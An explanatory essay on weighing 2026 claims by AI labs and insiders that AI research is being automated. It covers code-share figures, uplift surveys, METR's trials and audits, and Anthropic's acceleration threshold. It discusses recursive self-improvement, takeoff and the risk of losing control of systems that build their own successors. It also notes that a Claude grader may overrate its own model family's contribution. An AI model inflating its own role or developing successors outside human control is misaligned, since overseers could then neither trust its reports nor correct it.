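# How much weight to give experts' and insiders' claims that AI research is being automated

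## What automating AI research means

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work that people do to improve AI systems. That work includes both engineering and science: thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments, preparing data, training models and choosing among the results. The companies that develop the most capable models are called labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

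Researchers have long used one generation of AI models to help write the code for the next, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). But in 2026, leaders and staff of the labs began to say that AI now does much of the work and that progress has sped up as a result. If the effect is as strong as some expect, its consequences could rival those of the Enlightenment, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also raises the concern that people could lose control of systems that build their own successors.

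### How a lab makes a new model

Suppose a researcher thinks a model would reason better after training on a different mix of problems. An engineer, or increasingly an AI system, writes the code to try it. The team then trains two small models, one with the new mix and one without, and compares them. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the team repeats the experiment at several sizes before spending heavily on it. Ideas that keep working go into the final training run, the long computation that produces the full-size model. Other staff then test what the model can do and whether it is dangerous, and managers decide whether to release it, keep it for internal use or train it further. Researchers use what they learn at each stage to come up with new ideas.

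Anthropic divides these jobs into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). By its own account, in mid-2026 its model Claude could work out how to solve a loosely specified engineering problem, and could match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone had already specified. People still chose the goals, and Claude was still much worse than they were at choosing them.

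Most of the money goes on computing power, or compute. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, including sales and office staff, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) reading of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. But compute and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, more than salaries and everything else combined, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Part of that compute serves customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that in the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion spent on compute went on training, research and the staff's own use of Claude.

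The final training run accounts for a small share of what an AI company spends on R&D computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models that were never released. A final run is still expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 specialised chips for 90 to 165 days, which would cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion at rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These estimates are rough, and the OpenAI totals rest partly on projections that the company showed to investors, but they make it hard to doubt that labs spend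 more on working out what to train than on the final training runs.

This is why it helps to distinguish training compute, the computing power used for a model's training runs, from experiment compute, which is used to try out ideas. An AI system that writes code ten times faster lengthens the queue of experiments without adding any chips to run them on.

### From a finished task to a loop that sustains itself

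People who talk about automated research often conflate AI doing a task, AI making a researcher more productive, AI making progress faster, and a self-sustaining loop. Figures for Anthropic from autumn 2026 show how much these can differ.

Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. This is an example of AI doing a task, but the figure doesn't show whether any work was finished sooner.

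Uplift, by contrast, is how many times as much work a person or team gets done with AI as without it. According to the prospectus, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, but more code is not the same as more work done. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These estimates came from informal polls on the office chat service Slack, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, regarded them as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that people had answered with little effort and that a gain for one person does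 not carry over to a whole company.

METR's own estimate was of the speed-up of progress, meaning how many times faster capabilities improve than they did in a baseline period, here March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate for October 2026 was about 2, though METR would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. One company could therefore report "90 percent", "45 times", "12 times" and "twice" in the same season without contradicting itself, and only the last figure would measure how fast the models get better.

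And it covers a single lab. The whole field could be moving faster or slower than that, depending on what tools the rivals have and how quickly ideas leak from one company to the next. Nor does a speed-up reveal its own cause, because extra staff or extra chips can quicken progress too. (METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, again with wide uncertainty.)

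A self-sustaining loop is a further claim. Suppose a lab's models gain 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and AI help raises this to 20. If the pace then stays at 20, AI has sped progress up once. In a self-sustaining loop, the better models raise the pace again, to 30 and then to 45, without the lab adding people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration in roughly this way, as AI being enough to accelerate progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The more common word, takeoff, is a little looser. It means that progress keeps accelerating because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and computing power may keep growing as long as its growth doesn't have to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation of September 2026 suggested that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain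 itself, though it seemed to be strengthening.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" blurs these distinctions. Some people use it for any help that AI gives to AI development, while Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Even full autonomy would not guarantee that each improvement speeds up the next, since improvements could become harder to find. Companies also might not use AI for all the research it can do. AI systems might match human researchers at equal cost while slow adoption or regulation keeps people in the jobs.

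The idea of the loop dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

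Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's word "unquestionably". Useful ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or a shortage of chips or data, which intelligence alone does not supply, may hold up the loop. Good's argument also assumes a machine that outdoes people at everything, which the labs do not claim to have. Their statements in 2026 are about an earlier stage, in which AI does some of the work and people do the rest, and his argument does not cover how fast progress would be at that stage.

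### Two yardsticks

Saying that progress is twice as fast requires a scale to measure it on. Ordinary benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, work poorly over long periods because models get nearly full marks within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that estimates the AI models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together. Good results on hard tests raise a model's score, and a test counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Because the tests overlap in the models they cover, two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

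An ECI score means little until someone translates it into test results. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are small OpenAI models from August 2025. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini on its medium setting has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on mock papers for a mathematics competition for American school students, and 19% on FrontierMath, a far harder collection of problems. GPT-5 nano on its high setting has an ECI of about 139 and scored 8% on FrontierMath. For this pair, a gap of about three ECI points corresponds to a gap of 11 percentage points on FrontierMath.

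Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which METR used for part of its estimate. On either index, a speed-up is the number of points gained per year now divided by the number gained per year in the baseline period. A point near the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of progress as a point lower down, so this ratio could misstate the speed-up.

METR's time horizon measures the length of task that a model can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR collected tasks ranging from about a second of a software developer's work to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and measured each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. METR then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

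A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used. METR's first result for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. A "five-hour" model at 50% success fails about half of the five-hour tasks it attempts. The hours are how long a skilled human would take, and the model may take much more or much less time.

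### Why outsiders depend on statements

Applying these yardsticks requires a model to test, and labs keep their best models internal for months. According to The Indian Express, METR's data on Anthropic included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Including them raised the speed-up from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier to 1.9 in METR's analysis. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone with only the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

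Research records are harder to access than models. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would most like the labs to publish: how fast the labs' algorithms are becoming more efficient, how research spending splits between people, data and the different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They think companies could feasibly measure and share all of this. Public benchmarks can't replace this data because they measure what a model can do, not how much it speeds up the people who build the next one, as Anthropic itself points out.

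Anthropic's cuts to METR's report removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may well be a fair reason, but the cuts mean readers have to take a good part of even an outside review on trust. Hidden evidence can also point to faster progress than the public claims suggest. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

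For now, then, the public learns about automated research mainly from insiders, people who see a lab's unpublished models or data through their work or did so until recently. How far should a given statement from one of them move a careful listener? Working that out takes several steps:

1. Identify which claim the speaker is making.
2. Ask what the speaker can observe.
3. Weigh what the speaker stands to gain.
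4. Check how earlier forecasts turned out.
5. Convert faster tasks into faster progress.
6. Compare the claim with tests of what AI systems can do.
7. Read what auditors found inside a lab.
8. Decide in advance which observations would show a takeoff.
9. Combine the evidence into a judgment.

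## Identify which claim is being made

According to ABC News, Elon Musk said in March 2026 that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving Grok, the model made by his company xAI. His claim is hard to disprove because it would be true whether people's share of the work fell from 99% last year to 98% this year or to almost nothing.

To test a claim that people are "less in the loop", a listener has to fill in what the speaker left out. The claim needs a measure, such as the share of research tasks in which a person steps in, along with an amount and a date to compare with. Many statements also leave unclear whether they cover one lab or the whole industry. The verb matters too, because a system that could do a job may not be doing it, and a system that someone expects to do it may not exist. If the speaker names AI as the cause, the claim also needs some way to rule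 out other causes, such as more chips. It also matters whether the company, its own model or an outsider did the measuring.

### How much of the work AI does

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code its staff merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more. Both figures can be right, because the leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure counts only lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines, so people probably typed less than a fifth of the merged code. The 90% figure in the company's autumn prospectus could therefore reflect a rise of ten points since May, or it could result partly from a different way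 of counting.

The baseline for a claim also needs checking. In its June essay, Anthropic twice said that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, comparing once with 2021–2025 and once with 2024. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the two comparisons should give somewhat different multiples. Anthropic also said the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

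Even a carefully counted share of code supports only a weak claim, because people could still be deciding what every program should do.

OpenAI's claim of 6 September is about whole research tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had an automated research intern, which it defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, set the target in October 2025, when he called it plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September.

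"Well-defined" excludes work that people at OpenAI still do, such as setting research priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. "Can" doesn't commit the company to any success rate. OpenAI estimated how often its agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge their work on tasks that researchers had given them, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and the announcement is about tasks that take longer, "a few days". The announcement may well be true, since an intern who needs help with every other day-long assignment can still be useful, but it is a modest claim.

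OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio compares running times, in units of eight hours, so it doesn't show that the agents got three times as much done as the people. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic went further on 17 September with a claim about how its staff work. It announced that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale of automation levels (AL) devised by Epoch AI. Raj describes the main levels in *AI is now building AI*. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.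 At AL5 it works with no person involved, which would mean finding a problem, working out what to do about it, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In August more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research was at AL3 or above, and no part that the company measured had reached AL5.

Claude did the rating. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level.

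A model may overrate the contribution of its own family. The difference between "collaborates" and "leads" is also hard to judge from documents, because it depends on how closely a person directed the work, and much of that direction may go unrecorded. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level, provided the grader made the same mistakes in both months. But many tasks may have been just below AL4 in February, so a small improvement in the model could have moved a large share of them up to it. Outside raters could check the 26% by scoring a sample of the same tasks. They would also want to know how the index weighs a five-minute task against one that takes a month.

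### Faster progress, and two kinds of recursion

None of these figures concerns the speed of progress, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a claim about it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI "has been advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He thought the main reason was that AI systems were getting better at building their successors.

He thus made separate claims about a date, a pace and a cause, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others were right. Progress might have sped up in the spring, for instance, or because a large batch of new chips arrived. "Drastically" could fairly describe a speed-up by a factor of 1.8 or of 5. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, as Nicholas Zinner recounts in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), but that estimate covered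 only one company and an earlier period.

Amodei called this process recursive self-improvement and wrote that it was "starting to happen across the industry". He linked the words "across the industry" to *An Alien Mind* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. But Pachocki was stating an expectation. Internal results, which he did not describe, led him to expect strongly that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He thought that if development stayed on its current path, the systems of the next few years would probably drive their own development more and more. Anthropic had also placed recursive self-improvement in the future in its June essay, writing "We are not there yet."

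These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the speakers used the same phrase to mean two different things. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, names the two in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for laying more track. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball writes that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

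Amodei's September claim is about weak recursion, while Anthropic's "not there yet" is about the strong kind. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", where "full" indicates the strong kind. Without such a word, a speaker can move from evidence that AI writes most of the code to the dangers of a system that builds its successor unaided, and listeners may not notice that the subject has changed.

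Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion, on a large and quickly growing scale, and almost none of strong recursion. One of his arguments starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. He asks who specifies the tasks, and suspects that people usually do. But METR's phrase "well-specified tasks" describes the abilities it measured, not how Anthropic organises its research. The labs' own accounts better support Ball's conclusion, because in them people still choose the goals and no measured part of Anthropic's research runs without people.

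Weak recursion can still be fast. Ball thinks it could raise capabilities faster over the next year or so than ever before. His distinction is about who runs the research, whereas a takeoff depends on whether the pace keeps rising, so people could remain in charge of research that keeps accelerating. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly than people. This gives some reason to expect autonomy and speed to rise together, though a shortage of chips for experiments could weaken the link.

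*2027*, by the blogger The Random Archivist, reports that two of Google's leaders spoke of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in October. On 14 October, co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly said that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" and explained that researchers and models were working together on the next models, which is weak recursion. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai reportedly told investors on an earnings call that AI was already speeding up Google's training and release of models, and that he expected further acceleration within twelve months because of RSI. Both reports are second-hand, from a blogger who predicts that autonomous self-improvement will begin in 2027, and such short extracts may leave out qualifications that the speakers made. Pichai's claim is also about the speed of training and release, which doesn't necessarily mean faster progress,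 because a company can release models more often while improving each one by less.

The Random Archivist also reported on the system card, or safety document, that OpenAI published on 17 November for its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. "High" is a grade on OpenAI's own scale, so the rating means only that Astra meets the company's current definition of that grade, and does not by itself show that Astra can build a better version of itself. One test result is easier to interpret. When asked to speed up the training of a small language model, Astra cut the training time by 42.87% on average, and Sol by 14.59% under comparable conditions.

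The strongest statement is a forecast. In *Import AI 455*, published in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a 60% or greater chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. He defines this as a capability, a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", so his forecast could come true while people still run every lab.

The table orders the statements by how close the world would be to a self-sustaining loop if each were true. The forecasts come last because they concern the most advanced systems. Their position does not reflect how well the evidence supports them.

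| Date (2026) | Speaker | Claim | Definition used | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, for May | Anthropic | Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Lines merged into production and traceable to Claude | A count showing that people or other tools wrote more than a fifth of the lines |
| 6 September | OpenAI | It has an automated research intern | A system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled person a few days | A low success rate on such tasks, or success only when people take over much of the work |
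| 17 September | Anthropic, reported by Raj | Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research | AL4: AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | Outside raters placing many of those tasks at AL3 or lower |
| 17 November | OpenAI, reported by The Random Archivist | GPT-6.2 Astra is "High" for AI self-improvement | A grade on OpenAI's own scale | Test results below OpenAI's bar for that grade |
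| 14 October | Brin, reported by The Random Archivist | Google is "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" | Researchers and models make the next models together | Nothing, until Brin states how much help from AI would count |
| 28 October | Pichai, reported by The Random Archivist | AI already speeds up training and release at Google | None reported | Comparable models taking as long to train and release as they did before |
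| September | Amodei | AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build AI | AI's growing ability to build the next generation | Capabilities rising at the old pace, or extra chips and staff explaining most of the rise |
| 6 September | Pachocki | Present progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement" | Systems that increasingly drive their own development | A marked slowdown in the next few years although labs keep scaling up |
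| May | Clark | At least a 60% chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 | A system that could plausibly build its successor on its own | No single outcome, though the lack of such a system by 2029 would count against it |

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Companies can be far more exact when their own policies depend on the wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out stronger safeguards for when AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For AI research, the policy specifies two cases, either of which Anthropic will treat as reaching that point.

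One is that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", and this is the acceleration threshold that people usually have in mind when they ask whether the company has crossed its line. It has four parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
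- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest pace it has observed without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

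Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a 9-fold scale-up (3 × 3). Two normal years give an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), because each year's growth multiplies the last. Doubled progress therefore means an 81-fold scale-up in a single year, not 18-fold.

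In this example, if compute still only triples that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3) to meet the threshold, which is three normal years of improvement in one (3 × 3 × 3). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, similarly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that algorithmic progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic itself warns against confusing this doubling with a doubling of researchers' productivity.

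Anthropic added this more precise definition in April, after readers found the language about doubling in its February version unclear, according to its notes on the change (Anthropic, 2026).

The threshold is still loosely defined. It refers to "aggregate capabilities" without specifying an index, and two indices could produce different results. Anthropic first describes an acceleration that is "likely" related to automation, but the detailed conditions require only a "plausible" link, which is easier to satisfy. The words "or expect" matter most, because they let the company declare the threshold met based on a forecast, and it did so on 10 November, according to Zinner. This is sensible for a safety policy, because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But anyone who hears that Anthropic has met its threshold should ask whether the company has measured a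 doubling or predicted one.

### Three versions of Brin's remark

Brin's remark about the treadmill can be made nearly as exact. He could have meant any of the following claims, though the numbers are illustrations and not his.

1. **AI does a good part of the work.** In October 2026, Google's models led at least a tenth of the company's AI research tasks, at AL4 or above, in the judgment of outside raters who examined a random sample. If the raters found a share of 3%, the claim would be false.
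2. **AI makes progress faster.** Between October 2026 and October 2027, Google's best models gain at least 1.5 times as many points on the Epoch Capabilities Index as they gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025, and growth in compute and staff does not explain the difference. The claim fails if the gain is smaller, or if Google also bought enough extra chips to account for it.
3. **The loop sustains itself.** Google's rate of improvement rises in 2027 and again in 2028, although its compute and staff grow no faster than before. A single jump to a higher but steady pace would refute this.

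The claims also differ in who could check them and when. Google could settle the claim about work within weeks by letting raters see its records. Outsiders can track the index scores of released models, but they would need the company's figures on compute and staff to judge what caused a speed-up. Nobody can check the claim about the loop without at least two more years of data. Evidence about work will therefore probably arrive first, and people will be tempted to treat it as evidence for the other two claims.

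## Ask what the speaker can observe

People who work at a lab can observe things that outsiders can't. In October 2026, some Anthropic staff were using a model the public had never tried. They could see its test scores and knew which experiments had worked. They also knew how much of their day they now spent directing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

Labs also keep counts of their own AI use. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports that the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company published, reports that by August interactive agents were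 running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Uplift is harder to know, because nobody can observe how much the same people would have done in the same months without AI. An engineer who finishes a job in a day can only guess that it would otherwise have taken a week, and the guess probably gets worse as their memory of working without AI fades. Inside data only partly solves this problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", as ETV Bharat reported. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both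 organisations remained very uncertain about it.

An insider's account is good evidence of how well a new model handles a task, but much weaker evidence of how many times faster the work goes.

### A trial in which developers misjudged AI's effect

In spring 2025, METR ran a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who or what gets the treatment, to test how well people judge their own uplift from AI. Sixteen open-source developers worked on their own projects, where they had an average of five years' experience.

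Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure. Each developer picked tasks from their own to-do list and split the large ones into pieces of an hour or two, for a total of 246 tasks across all developers. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers recorded their screens while they worked and reported the time spent, and after each task with AI they estimated how much time it had saved. Because they made their forecasts before knowing whether they could use AI, METR could compare forecast and actual times without the assignment biasing the forecasts.

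The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But the developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which is far outside that range, so the trial is stronger evidence that they misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down by much.

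The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor called Cursor Pro, and they worked on mature projects that they knew well, where an assistant helps less than on unfamiliar code. The trial therefore does not show that the tools of late 2026 slow anyone down. The developers' misjudgment is more worrying for anyone who relies on self-reports, because they were skilled and were estimating the effect on tasks they had just finished.

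### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. The 57 participants, including 10 developers from the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they came to distrust the follow-up's results.

This time the raw figures suggested a gain. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. At face value, neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

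Some developers declined to take part in METR's study because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Those who took part chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% told METR they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours alone.

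A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI does best, the experimenters see a cut from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%. (The numbers are invented, apart from the 2 and 20 hours.)

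One developer also completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was running.

METR (2026) concluded that the raw figures were probably a lower bound and that developers were likely getting a bigger speed-up in early 2026 than a year before, but it considered its data very weak evidence for how much bigger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February stated the direction more firmly, saying that recent models appeared to "cause material acceleration".

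As AI gets better, fewer people will agree to work without it, which makes it harder to run the experiment that would show how much it helps. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, and trials in which everybody gets the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but they would be less like real work. A lab that tried such a trial on its own researchers would probably meet even more reluctance, since they are among the heaviest users of AI.

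### What Anthropic's staff report

Without trials inside labs, the best-known figures come from asking staff. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They said they used Claude in 60% of their work. The company has since published several more estimates, some in the system cards for new models.

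| Date | Model | Who answered | Reported productivity, compared with no AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude models of the time | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times | The AI Report |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times | Anthropic's system card |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Mean 2.5 times, range 1.3 to 8 times | Anthropic's system card |
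| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 staff | Median 4 times | The Decoder |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | Staff using the model | About 6 times | The Indian Express |
| October 2026 | Most capable internal model | Staff using the model | About 12 times | The Indian Express |

The rows rise from 1.5 to 12 in fourteen months, but they don't form a single series. Some figures are medians and others are means, which a few enthusiasts can raise a lot. Some surveys covered heavy users, while others were broader. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself thought the true figure for Mythos Preview was somewhat below 4.

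The figures also depend on what people take "productive" to mean. In the August 2025 study, 27% of the work staff did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. An agent might take an hour to build an interactive chart that would have taken a researcher two working days by hand, which makes the researcher 16 times as fast on that task. But if the chart wasn't important enough to build by hand, the project has gained much less than two days.

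METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside the labs, between February and April 2026, and tried to measure speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys give inflated figures because they think of the tasks they now do with AI, including those that wouldn't have been worth doing without it.

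Seven of the 349 respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work for another, but that the gain was more in quantity than in value. These few cases can't settle how to read Anthropic's polls, but they show that someone can sincerely claim "10x" without a visible jump in what they produce.

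METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect. The survey's sample is also far from representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

### A survey with a lot resting on it

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. The model already scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short. The argument therefore rested mainly on staff opinion, much of it from the 16 people who answered for Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

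METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey couldn't support such a conclusion. The sample of sixteen people was small, and METR doubted that staff could judge the limits of a model they had spent little time with. The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all sixteen put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%. METR proposed adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write down any percentage.

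METR also worried about the survey's framing. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher tier of safeguards. It then labelled the table containing the key question as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. That label might have made respondents hesitate to say that they did expect to see them.

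Five respondents at first chose an answer above the lowest, and Anthropic followed up with them. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressured them heavily, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can still bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

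METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. That conclusion applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

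This case suggests that insiders may not always exaggerate what AI can do. The survey's wording and follow-ups could have made the model look less capable than it was. When a survey asks how much AI helps, the answers may well be biased upwards. To correct for bias, a listener has to know what respondents thought their answers would be used for.

### The October polls

The figure of 12 came from polls with weaker methods than most earlier surveys. METR discounted the answers as low-effort and about individual gains. The respondents were also using the most capable internal model, and they may have been the people whose work suited it best.

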